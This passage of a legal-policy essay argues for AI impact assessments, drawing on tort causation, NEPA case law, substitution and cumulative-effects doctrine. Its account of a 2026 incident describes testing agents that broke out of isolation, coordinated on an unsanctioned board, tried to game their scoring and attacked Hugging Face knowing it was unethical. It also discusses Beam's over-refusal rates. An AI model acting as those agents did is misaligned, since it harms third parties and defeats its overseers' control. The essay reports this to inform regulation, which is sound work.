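The fertiliser cases are a closer comparison than an attack on a nuclear plant, because criminals use a model to attack other people, whereas terrorists would attack the plant itself. But a fertiliser company does not see how its product is used after the sale. A developer that hosts its model receives the criminal's requests, and its own machines write the program that breaks into a hospital. Publishing a model's weights is more like selling fertiliser, except that the developer can find out beforehand how useful the model would be for causing harm.

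The claim that an attack would be extraordinary does not apply to frontier AI either. According to the Restatement's commentary, which Roth quotes, a person should expect crime where the situation offers a temptation to which "a recognizable percentage of humanity is likely to yield", or where unusually vicious people are likely to be. If a model has 500 million users and one in a million would commit a serious crime with it, that minute percentage is still 500 people. A service open to most of the internet also plainly reaches unusually vicious people.

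Public defence can fail, and it protects some targets better than others. An air force guards the skies over New Jersey, but a hospital's last defence may be its own overworked IT department. Even strong defences only make an attack less likely to succeed, so an assessor should include them when estimating the risk. The assessment is more useful where defences are weak.

The Ninth Circuit's point about consistency applies fairly well to developers. A company that forbids hacking in its terms of use and tests its models for hacking skill cannot credibly call such attacks speculative. Roth correctly replied that taking precautions does not by itself create a duty to study the danger. The duty should apply to every frontier developer, whether or not it tests for the danger.

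Secrecy is a problem for AI assessments because a detailed account of how a model helps attackers would itself help attackers. The Navy's solution works here too. The developer completes the full study and gives it to the regulator, and the public gets a version without the dangerous details. Outsiders must then trust the regulator to have read the rest carefully, as Mothers for Peace had to.

### When someone else's crime is no excuse

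Under liability law, only some intervening acts by other people, called superseding acts, relieve the first actor of liability. A driver who breaks a pedestrian's leg will normally have to pay for the extra harm if a doctor then sets the leg badly. But if a fellow patient with an old grudge stabs her on the ward, the driver won't have to pay for the stabbing, even though she was in the hospital because of him.

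The Restatement (Third) of Torts, which has replaced the older list of six factors, explains the difference through section 29, which makes a careless person liable only for harm that results from the risks that made the conduct careless. A man who hands a loaded gun to a small child is careless because the child may shoot somebody. If she drops the gun and breaks her toe, he isn't liable for the injury on that ground. Section 34 applies the same limit when another person's act, or a force of nature, also contributes to the harm.

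Under Section 19, conduct can also be careless because it enables someone else's misconduct. Suppose a caretaker leaves the keys to every flat hanging by the street door, and a burglar uses them. The burglar chose freely and is more to blame. But leaving the keys there is careless because of the risk of burglary, so it would make no sense for the burglar's choice to excuse the caretaker.

Under these rules, the developer may well owe nothing for the hospital attack. If it tested the model, took sensible precautions and was outwitted by a skilled criminal, it was not careless. But if it knew that the model could break into hospitals and dropped its safeguards to win customers, the release was careless because of the risk of attack, so the criminal's choice to attack is a poor defence.

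Before a court can decide which of a release's risks made it careless, someone has to identify the risks, which is the purpose of an impact assessment. A rule about intervening acts can limit what a developer pays for, but it is not a sensible reason to skip the assessment, because applying the rule depends on what the assessment finds.

### What the chatbot lawsuits have decided

American courts have so far settled little about causation in AI cases. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son killed himself. Courts have traditionally tended to treat suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the causal chain. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida nevertheless let most of the claims proceed, and treated the app as a product for the claims about its design. A judge at that stage assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true,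 so the ruling did not find that the app caused the boy's death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. That November, OpenAI denied causing his death and argued that he had violated its terms of use. These are the parties' claims, not court findings. The terms-of-use argument seems weak as a general rule, because it would let any developer escape responsibility for a foreseeable misuse by forbidding it in its terms.

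Plaintiffs have since brought cases closer to the hospital attack, in which a user harmed somebody else. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) describes a suit by a woman who says the chatbot fed her former boyfriend's delusions. He allegedly used it to write false clinical reports about her and sent them to her family, colleagues and clients. She alleges he could not otherwise have produced such convincing documents so quickly, a but-for claim that OpenAI can contest.

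Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026. Its claims include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), and the Florida Attorney General wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. The state cites an April 2025 shooting at Florida State University in which a student killed two people and wounded six. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reports that court documents revealed more than 270 messages between the student and ChatGPT. The number of messages is a measure of how much he used the chatbot, but whether it contributed to the shooting depends on what its answers contained and what he would have done without them.

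The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a private suit filed in California, includes claims for failure to warn and defective design. Such claims typically depend on which dangers the company knew or should have known about.

### When the model is the intervening actor

In July 2026, AI agents rather than a person committed the intervening act. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had started tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that use software tools to work through a task, and meant each to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

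The three investigators, two from the evaluation group METR and one from the safety research organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and read transcripts of the agents' work. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and these agents looked for ways to cheat the automatic scoring. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Wijk and colleagues conclude from the agents' written reasoning that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined it anyway.

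The damage was fairly limited. Hugging Face said the attackers accessed five customer datasets but affected no other customer-facing models, data or applications (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI published its own findings on the same day as the independent report (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

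The agents were running in OpenAI's research environment on a task that OpenAI had set, and no deployer, customer or criminal took part, so the attack was not a downstream effect. A law that covered only what happens after release would miss this attack, however far the law tracked products, users and copies.

If OpenAI called the agents' conduct a superseding act, the old six-factor list, which favoured the Commission at Oyster Creek, would give almost the opposite result. There was no third person, the agents acted within a situation that OpenAI had created, and nobody can sue an agent or weigh its guilt against its maker's. The harm was also of the kind that makes hacking tests dangerous. A court that excuses a caretaker because of a burglar's act can still hold the burglar responsible, but excusing a developer because of its agents' acts would leave nobody to hold responsible. Wild animals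 pose a similar problem, and the law has long held their keepers liable for harm the animals do when they escape, even if the keepers locked the cage.

### California's suit

California sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November 2026, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. It seeks court orders to change the company's practices, civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, and the surrender of profits. A claim to end a nuisance deals more with future harm than a claim for damages does, so it is closer to what an impact assessment covers.

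In *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, the California Attorney General calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The complaint alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, omits or removes safeguards while experimenting with them, and missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. It also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua adds that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The filing is recent, and no court has tested these allegations yet.

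Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, reacted differently. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, she called it "an absolutely wild incident" and described what had surprised her. The two views can be reconciled, because an assessment has to identify the kind of harm but not the exact events that lead to it. An assessor in June 2026 would probably not have predicted a message board with 1,200 participants. But if asked what could go wrong when a company runs thousands of hacking agents at once, the assessor would have put an escape that damaged someone else's computers near the top of the list.

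OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That may help OpenAI in court, but it also supports requiring impact assessments to cover the risk, because a risk that the whole industry has identified is foreseeable.

The complaint also cites nearly a decade of the company's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks as evidence against it. Plaintiffs could use a candid impact assessment the same way.

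### Starting before release

An AI law should therefore require a developer to assess the impacts of training, testing and its own use of a model before those activities start. For the July tests, the useful questions were whether the agents could get out, whether they could reach each other, what the monitoring would catch, and how fast staff could stop everything. The developer had complete control over all of these conditions, so a duty to study them is easier to justify than a duty to study anything that happens after release.

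One objection is that a frontier developer runs far too many experiments to assess each one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a similar problem with licence renewals. It listed 92 environmental issues, resolved 69 of them in one general study for all plants, and left 23 for separate work at each site. A developer could likewise write one assessment for a class of tests and add to it when a model is much more capable than the last one, or when staff plan to switch off a safeguard. This would not catch everything, and it would depend on a good list of classes, which somebody outside the company ought to check.

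### The five cases when others choose

In case C, the criminal's choice is a reason to limit what the developer pays, but it doesn't justify a narrower assessment. The assessment should cover the model's hacking skill, how well the safeguards stop a determined user, and what kinds of target are most exposed. How much the model adds to what the criminal could have done without it is a separate question.

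In case D, one firm copies the model and swindlers then use the copy, so two deliberate acts stand between the developer and the victims. Under the Third Circuit's reasoning, that would probably end the inquiry. But the number of acts is of little use to an assessor, because both are predictable. To establish liability, the victims would need to show that the developer knew, or should have known, that copies without safeguards would reach criminals. The main reason to guard against copying may be to protect the developer's own business, and if so, fraud is not the risk that made it careless to leave the service open.

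The employer in case B fine-tunes the hiring screen in good faith, and courts are generally more willing to trace harm through an innocent or careless act than through a crime. A dishonest employer might instead tell the model to reject everyone over fifty and invent other reasons for the rejections. The developer should test whether its model would comply, because such an employer is as foreseeable as the criminal in case C and probably more common.

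In case A, the user's decision to believe the chatbot is hardly an independent act, since the developer offers the product for people to rely on.

The rules on superseding acts offer very little guidance on case E, because they apply to wrongdoing and nobody in case E has done wrong. Thousands of firms deliberately hire fewer beginners, lawfully and for ordinary business reasons, and some developers advertise their models for that purpose. The firms' decisions are no reason to leave the reduction in beginner jobs out of the assessment. A developer's better argument for leaving it out is that each firm could have bought much the same model from a competitor.

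## Substitution: harm that would have happened anyway

If customers could have bought a similar model from a competitor, a developer can argue that its own release changes nothing. This is a more serious argument than the claim that an assessment can stop at a criminal's choice, because an effect that would occur with or without a release is no reason to hold the model back. But somebody has to show that the effect would occur either way, and in a case about coal, a federal agency just assumed that it would.

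### Coal that somebody else would dig

The Bureau of Land Management planned to lease four tracts of federal land in Wyoming's Powder River Basin to mining companies. The tracts held about two billion tons of coal and would extend the lives of two mines that produced almost a fifth of the country's supply. Burning the coal would release about 382 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, roughly 6 per cent of US emissions in 2008.

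In its 2010 environmental impact statement, the Bureau found that emissions would not appreciably differ whether or not it leased the tracts, because power stations would otherwise buy the same amount of coal from other mines. Two environmental groups sued, and in *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017) the Tenth Circuit held that this assumption had no support in the Bureau's evidence and was "irrational" in any case.

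The Bureau had itself written that the replacement coal would cost more, and power companies burn less coal when its price rises. One government forecast it relied on predicted that if coal cost 52 per cent more in 2030, the country would use 16 per cent less. The Bureau replied that growing demand for electricity would outweigh the effect of price. But demand would grow whether or not the Bureau leased the land, so that growth was not evidence that the country would burn the same amount of coal either way. The court ordered a corrected statement but left the leases in force. Companies were already mining three of the tracts.

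### How much do other producers replace?

The usual answer is some of it, and economists can estimate how much from two numbers. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 per cent. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which other producers raise their output. If a mine closes, the price rises until the buyers' cuts and the other producers' extra output together fill the gap. The share that other producers replace is therefore roughly:

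supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

The forecast implies a demand elasticity of about 0.3, which is 16 divided by 52. If, for illustration, the other mines' supply elasticity is 1.2, they would replace 1.2 ÷ (1.2 + 0.3), or 80 per cent, of the missing coal. The other 20 per cent would not be burned, which would save about 76 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, minus the emissions from any gas that power stations burned instead. On these figures the Bureau was right about four-fifths of the coal, but its error still came to about 1 per cent of national emissions.

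The government's National Energy Modeling System can do this calculation in far more detail. The Tenth Circuit required the Bureau only to stop relying on an assumption that contradicted basic economics, not to use the system.

Under the formula, perfect substitution is a fair assumption only if buyers ignore the price or other producers can supply any amount without charging more. No coal mine can do that, but a company that has published a model's weights very nearly can, since another download costs it almost nothing. The substitution argument that failed for coal is therefore more plausible for AI.

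### Marginal risk, and the baseline it needs

The AI version of the argument concerns marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and other tools make possible. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) made it the centre of a six-step method for judging models with published weights. The assessor identifies the threat, describes the risk and the defences that exist without the model, and looks for evidence that the model adds to the risk. She then asks how easily defenders could respond, and states her assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier misuse studies against these steps and found six incomplete. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what already exists.

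A model may add a little or a lot to the harm that would have happened anyway. Kapoor and colleagues thought that open models added little to the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools, but a great deal to the faking of sexual images of real people, which had previously taken some skill. Their finding about software flaws is now far too old to rely on, given what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face.

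The result depends heavily on the baseline the assessor compares the model with, which could be a web search, the models from some past year, the developer's previous model, or the rival models and open weights available now. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a trial in which Claude Opus 4 improved people's results on weapons-related tasks 2.53-fold, and Claude Sonnet 4 improved them 1.70-fold. With Sonnet 4 as the baseline, Opus 4 improves results only about 1.5-fold.

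A current example is Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model with published weights. Beam scored 61 per cent on a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, where 31 per cent beats the median expert. But all 13 open models in the comparison scored above 31 per cent, and the top five were within a point of each other. Reflection AI rates Beam's effect on serious risks as "Limited", meaning that it makes no material difference relative to comparable open models. That may well be true, but the makers of the other leading models could say the same of theirs, and anyone can now download several models that outscore the median expert.

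### What the trials measured

Test scores measure what a model knows, but an assessor also needs to know how much the model helps people, which researchers call "uplift". The *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) define uplift as the change in human capability or performance due to having AI. Two large trials measured uplift for beginners in biology and had very different results.

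*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of hands-on tasks. All had the internet, and about half also had leading AI models. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be chance. When the researchers later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have hindered people somewhat or helped them a lot. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

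In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on biology problems at a computer. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores available. Participants knew which group they were in, and only ten answered the written and multiple-choice questions, so the result depends on fewer people than the total suggests.

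The most likely explanation for the gap is that 2025 models were much better at answering questions than at guiding hands-on lab work. That may already have changed. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the laboratory trial's transcripts and found that the models had made serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. They expect that later trials could find more uplift.

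Both trials used the internet alone as their baseline and let participants switch between several companies' models, so they measured the models' combined effect. A developer can't use either trial to determine what its own model adds for somebody who already has the others.

### Ten developers and a harm of 100

Suppose ten developers have interchangeable models, and if at least one of them releases its model, a harm of 100 occurs, such as a hundred hospital attacks a year. Further releases add no harm, because criminals need only one model.

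Each developer assumes that the other nine will release. On that assumption, the hospitals suffer 100 attacks whether or not it releases its own model, so it reports a marginal contribution of zero. All ten developers calculate this correctly, yet their contributions add up to zero instead of 100. The but-for test failed in the same way for the two ski resorts that opened in the same winter.

The zeros come from counting rivals' releases in advance. If the developers released one at a time, and each compared its model with what was already on the market, the first would report 100 and the other nine would report zero, which gives the correct total. But the first developer may expect rivals to follow. If it thinks each of the nine will release with probability *p*, independently of the others, its expected contribution is 100 × (1 − *p*)⁹. This is 39 if *p* is 10 per cent, but only 0.2 if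 *p* is 50 per cent, so a developer that considers its rivals as likely as not to release can dismiss almost all the harm. If all ten reason this way, they all release, as each expected the others might.

The choice of baseline changes the figures as follows:

| Baseline | Each developer reports | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| The other nine models are available | 0 | 0 |
| What is on the market that day | 100 for the first, 0 for the rest | 100 |
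| None of the ten models is available | 100 | 1,000 |
| The average over every possible order of release | 10 | 100 |

Economists call the last figure the Shapley value. It is a reasonable way to divide a bill, because the shares add up to the total harm. A court that used the third row to set damages would award ten times the loss. Using the third row in a study causes little trouble, since each reader correctly learns from it that the model is capable of helping with a hundred attacks.

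### Why not drop the comparison?

An assessment that doesn't compare the risks with and without a model would count risks the model doesn't change. Almost any model can explain how a common poison works, but library books explain it too. If the regulator made the developer block such answers, poisoners would look the subject up elsewhere, while nurses and crime novelists would lose a convenient source. In Reflection AI's own tests, Beam refused or deflected 88.9 per cent of harmful requests but answered only 81.5 per cent of harmless ones. Leaving some harmless requests unanswered may be justified if the refusals prevent harm, but not if they only send people to another website.

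This is a good reason to make the comparison, but not to report only its result. A developer could state how well beginners do with its model, with the best open model and with a web search. Readers could then see both the total and the difference. This would add little work, because the developer has to measure all three anyway to calculate the marginal figure.

A regulator could also fix the baseline, for example at the tools available in 2023, so that developers cannot each count the others' later releases as part of it. But by 2033, assessments using that baseline would attribute to every new model a decade of progress that nobody could undo. If the regulator instead moved the baseline forward each year, assessments would leave out earlier increases in risk, which can add up even when each is small. Fixed baselines therefore work best when assessments also use a current one.

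Neither remedy shows what would happen if all ten developers held back or adopted the same safeguard. A single developer can't realistically bring that about, but a government that can bind all ten may be able to. The government should therefore commission a joint assessment of the whole class of models, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission studied issues common to all its plants at once. The two biology trials are already close to being part of such an assessment.

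### Clauses about rivals

Several companies have written the substitution argument into their safety frameworks, which describe the precautions they will take as their models improve. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and that at least six of these organisations referred in some way to competitors' models in them.

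OpenAI's clause, as it then stood, let the company relax its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI had to rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it publicly. It also had to remain more protective than the other developer. This last condition stops two companies from undercutting each other indefinitely, but it still lets the least careful company determine how far the others can relax their safeguards.

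Anthropic's version covered a rival that had passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards or was "on track to imminently pass" one. Anthropic might then lower its own requirements, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. The words "on track" make the exception depend on a forecast, which was also the problem with the ten developers. Two companies could each see the other approaching the threshold and relax their requirements before either had passed it.

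Meta went furthest, treating a model as a critical risk in its framework only if the threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". This is the but-for test, which none of the ten models in the example would meet.

Williams and colleagues object that companies can rarely verify the facts on which these clauses depend. A company struggles to measure its own model's abilities, let alone a rival's, and it cannot see all of a rival's safeguards. Even if it judges both correctly, the total risk stays the same only if criminals know about the laxer model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. Williams and colleagues doubt that these conditions usually hold. They add that a regulator would be unlikely to let an airline cut safety because a competitor had more fatal crashes.

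The case for the clauses is weakest for accidents. A criminal may seek out the model with the fewest safeguards, but people who get bad medical advice from a chatbot didn't choose it for that reason. If a company drops a safeguard because a rival lacks it, the company's own customers stay and get worse answers.

Courts may also reject the reasoning behind such a clause when a company relies on it. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause his cancer. No single mine could have saved him by taking precautions, yet some courts would hold all five liable. If courts will set aside the but-for test when awarding damages, a legislature has little reason to insist on it for an impact assessment, which is only a study.

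### Which of the five harms would happen anyway?

In case A, the user might otherwise have asked a pharmacist, searched the web or used another chatbot. The developer should compare the model's error rate with the rates for those sources, which may be higher. But a model that gives better advice than the web can still make thousands of people ill, and the developer can reduce that number regardless of what the web contains.

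The hiring screen in case B replaces human recruiters, so the employer should compare the two. But one recruiter's prejudice affects only one firm's applicants, and an older applicant can try elsewhere. If many firms build their screens on the same model, they may all reject her for the same reason. The employer would not see this by comparing one screen with one recruiter.

Substitution is a strong argument in case C if criminals can already download an equally capable model. The developer can check this fairly easily by running its hacking tests on the best open models. The argument is much weaker if the equally capable model is hosted by a rival, because the rival may be blocking the same criminals.

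In case D, the swindlers could have written their messages with another open model, so the copy may add little to ordinary fraud. It could add much more if the original was well ahead of the open models. The copy would also be a comparable system without safeguards, which is the condition set by the clauses about rivals. A law should not let the original developer cite a copy of its own model as a reason to relax its safeguards.

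Case E is a real example of the ten developers' problem. Each developer can truthfully report that it contributed nothing, so a labour ministry that wants to know how many jobs the models have replaced in total will have to study them together.

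## Cumulative effects: small contributions that add up

A cumulative assessment estimates the total harm from all projects first, then each project's part in it. A labour ministry would be making one if it worked out how many jobs all the models together had replaced. Because the total is estimated first, no developer can dismiss it by pointing to a competitor. American agencies had to include a cumulative assessment in their environmental studies for most of the past fifty years, and the European Union still requires them. It is the only test from environmental law designed for something like case E, but assessors in several countries have tried it for decades and often done it badly.

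### A definition repealed, restored and repealed again

In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality included cumulative effects in regulations that bound every federal agency. Its definition, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), covered other people's actions, including those that were "individually minor but collectively significant" and those that were only reasonably foreseeable, so an agency could not leave out a project merely because it belonged to someone else.

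The Council repealed the definition in 2020. Under the replacement text, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), agencies were generally to ignore effects that were remote in time or place or came at the end of a lengthy causal chain. They also had to ignore effects they had no power to prevent and effects that "would occur regardless of the proposed action". The new rule applied strict versions of the proximate cause, control and substitution tests, and removed the cumulative effects test, the only one that could catch effects the other three miss.

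The Council on Environmental Quality restored cumulative impacts to its NEPA rules in 2022, according to Harvard EELP's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*, and withdrew all its NEPA regulations in 2025. The Council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) explains that President Carter ordered the Council to write the rules in 1977 and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The Council concluded that without the order, it had no authority to bind other agencies. This reasoning concerns the Council's powers and has no bearing on whether cumulative assessment is useful.

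NEPA does not mention cumulative effects. Scarlett (2025), the Council's chief of staff, pointed this out in a memo, *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act*, and advised agencies to study any reasonably foreseeable effect, whether or not it was called cumulative. New guidance replaced the memo in September 2025. On Scarlett's reading, the repeal may have changed little, because if five foreseeable projects will together wipe out a herd, the loss of the herd is foreseeable too. But since *Seven County*, an agency may treat the other four as separate projects and leave them out. The permitting Act of December 2026 has not clearly settled the matter.

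State law can differ from federal law. California's transport department, Caltrans, still keeps its *Guidance for Preparers of Cumulative Impact Analysis* online for reviews under state law, with a warning that the federal regulations it cites no longer exist.

The European Union's directive on environmental assessment, which the UK Supreme Court applied to the Surrey oil wells, still requires a developer to describe "the cumulation of effects with other existing and/or approved projects". This is narrower than the 1978 American definition, which also covered foreseeable projects that had not yet been approved. An AI law should follow the American wording, because most models don't need approval and a list of the models on the market in March may be out of date by June.

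Counting future projects also makes it harder to game the substitution argument. In the example of the ten interchangeable models, a developer that expected its rivals to release could report a marginal risk close to zero. In a cumulative assessment, the same developer would have to report the whole harm of 100. A developer required to report both figures gains much less from exaggerating its rivals' plans.

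### Starting with the deer

*Considering Cumulative Effects Under NEPA*, the Council's handbook for assessors, opens by explaining why agencies need to study cumulative effects. Federal decisions had improved since 1970, but unwanted changes to the environment continued, largely in small increments, and reviews had mostly looked at one project at a time.

Suppose the Forest Service is now considering the ski resort in the valley where ranches, a road and a housing estate have already used up much of the deer's winter land. The figures below are invented to illustrate the method.

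The assessor starts with the herd she is worried about and works outwards to everything that affects it, whereas an ordinary assessment starts with the project and works outwards to everything it affects. She then sets boundaries that suit the deer. They cover the whole winter range instead of just the permit area, and a period that starts before the ranches and runs as far ahead as she can foresee other building. Within those boundaries, she lists every action that takes winter land, whoever is responsible. She also establishes a baseline, which is the condition of the range without the resort.

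| Action | Hectares taken | Winter range left |
|---|---|---|
| None (before settlement) | 0 | 10,000 |
| Ranches | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Road | 500 | 7,500 |
| Housing estate | 1,200 | 6,300 |
| Ski resort (proposed) | 200 | 6,100 |
| Hotels (expected) | 250 | 5,850 |

Next she combines the effects. In the table they add up, but effects can also interact. If the road cuts the range in two and the deer won't cross it, they lose far more than the 500 hectares under the tarmac.

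She then compares the result with a threshold. Suppose biologists think the herd will die out with less than 6,000 hectares. The resort alone would leave 6,100 and the hotels alone 6,050, so each would pass if the agency studied it separately. Together, they would leave only 5,850.

Last, she states the resort's share of the loss: 200 of 4,150 hectares, or about 5 per cent. That figure is correct but doesn't help the Forest Service much. Before the resort, only 300 hectares remained above the threshold, and the resort would take two-thirds of them. Reporting a project's share of what remains above the threshold gives the agency a figure it can act on.

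### Why assessors do it badly

In *The Impotence of Cumulative Effects Assessment in Canada* (2006), Peter Duinker and Lorne Greig concluded that the practice fell so far short of its promise that continuing it unchanged might do more harm than good. Canadian law had made cumulative effects part of each project's own assessment, where everyone focused on getting the project approved. The decisive step was comparing total effects with ecological thresholds, but assessors rarely knew those thresholds. They also handled possible future developments poorly.

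*The Challenges and Opportunities in Cumulative Effects Assessment* (Foley et al., 2017) examined how practitioners worked in California, British Columbia, Queensland and New Zealand, which all have well-developed environmental laws. The practitioners defined "impact" differently, and so chose different baselines, scales and standards of significance. Two competent practitioners could presumably study the same valley and disagree about whether its deer population was at risk.

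A badly chosen baseline does the most harm, because an assessor can easily get it wrong while appearing careful. An assessor who starts from today's 6,300 hectares will report that the resort takes 3 per cent of the range. The assessor of the next project starts from 6,100 and reports a similar share, and neither records that the range was once 10,000. Comparing a project with a very large total also makes its impact look small, as when an assessor gives the Utah railway's emissions as a share of the world's.

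Developers could easily repeat these mistakes. The threshold is an even bigger problem in their case than in the case of deer, because nobody knows how few beginners a profession can hire before it runs short of experienced people.

### Splitting a project to stay small

A size threshold gives people a reason to keep their projects just below it. Irish law required an assessment for new forestry only above 200 hectares and for peat extraction only above 50. In *Commission v Ireland* (C-392/96, 1999), the European Court of Justice held that thresholds like these violated the directive because they exempted projects that could together have significant effects.

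Ireland had a rule against splitting forestry projects, which added up whatever one applicant planted on adjoining land within three years. But several applicants could each plant slightly less than the limit on adjoining plots, and nobody would assess any of it. Machines had greatly intensified peat extraction and valuable bog was steadily disappearing, yet no extraction project had undergone an assessment.

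A frontier developer could split a large improvement into small releases without meaning to. Suppose it updates its model every month, and each version is 4 per cent better than the last on some measure of hacking skill. No single update looks worth a new assessment, but after a year the model is 60 per cent better. A regulator can prevent this by making the developer compare each update with the last version it assessed rather than the last one it released. The European Commission's one-third threshold for companies that modify a model needs similar treatment, since four modifications that each use a tenth of the original computation add up to 40 per cent.

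The Irish ruling also covers cases where every developer behaves honestly. A threshold can still be faulty if it exempts a whole class of projects that together do serious harm.

### When several proposals need one study

American courts have had to decide when an agency must study several projects together. In the early 1970s coal companies were making plans across the Northern Great Plains, in parts of Wyoming, Montana and the Dakotas, and the Sierra Club wanted the Interior Department to write an environmental impact statement for the whole region. In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976) the Supreme Court ruled that the department did not have to. The department had a national coal programme and several local proposals, but nobody had proposed a regional plan, so there was no regional decision for a statement to inform.

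The Court added that if proposals with cumulative effects on a region are pending before an agency at the same time, "their environmental consequences must be considered together". The agency has to judge which proposals belong together. The Court was interpreting NEPA itself, so the duty doesn't depend on the regulations that the Council later withdrew. After *Seven County*, though, judges would probably defer even more to the agency's judgment.

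The *Kleppe* rule works only when proposals are pending before an agency. Developers that can release models without permission have no pending proposals to consider together, so an AI law that copied the rule word for word could go years without requiring a joint study. It would be better to require one on a fixed schedule, such as every year, regardless of what anyone has proposed.

### Forty models under a 1 per cent limit

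Suppose a regulator lets a developer release any model with less than a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a year. Forty models are in use, each with an independent 0.5 per cent chance. Every developer measures its own risk correctly and passes.

The chance that one model causes no disaster in a year is 0.995, so the chance that none of the forty causes one is 0.995^40, or about 0.82. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore about 18 per cent a year and about 63 per cent over five years. To keep the yearly total below 1 per cent, the regulator would have to limit each model's risk to about 0.025 per cent, or one in 4,000, which is too small for anyone to measure. It would also have to tighten that limit whenever another model arrived.

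However, models are unlikely to be independent. Developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods, so one undiscovered fault could affect all of them. Correlation changes the result a great deal:

| Source of each model's 0.5% risk | Chance of at least one disaster a year |
|---|---|
| Entirely the model's own | 18% |
| Half its own, half a cause common to all forty | 10% |
| Entirely a cause common to all forty | 0.5% |

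The average number of disasters is the same in all three rows, at one every five years, so the last row is less reassuring than it looks. With a common cause, disasters arrive forty at a time, about once in two centuries. A country that could cope with one disaster every five years might not survive forty in the same week. These situations can't be told apart from the developer's own assessment, because its figure is 0.5 per cent in every row.

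Independence is a reasonable assumption for some accidents, such as agents escaping during one company's tests, but not for misuse if a fixed number of criminals are looking for a model and any of the forty will do. If agents from different companies deal with each other, each model may also be more dangerous in the world than it was alone in the laboratory, in which case the 0.5 per cent figure is too low.

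### Harm without a decisive event

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive catastrophes, such as an AI system seizing power, from accumulative ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption each weaken society a little, until it collapses under a shock that it could once have absorbed. Limits on the chance of disaster assume that a disaster happens at a particular time, and Kasirzadeh questions that assumption. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces one accumulative path, in which capable AI spreads, pushes people out of paid work and leaves them unable to afford necessities.

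*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their institutions without any sudden breakthrough or hostile machine. Governments and companies respond to what people want partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and buy things. If AI can do more of this at lower cost, each company and government has a reason to depend on people less, and may fall behind if it refuses. They then have less reason to serve people. People who have lost economic power also find it harder to change the laws that might restore it.

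The argument's weak point is its claim that governments serve people because they depend on them. Pensioners do little paid work, but rich democracies spend heavily on them because they vote. Oil money has allowed some governments to ignore their citizens, but Norway's government still serves its own. A defender could reply that the vote itself spread when governments needed mass armies and large workforces, and may not survive long without that need. Neither side can cite a democracy that has stopped needing both.

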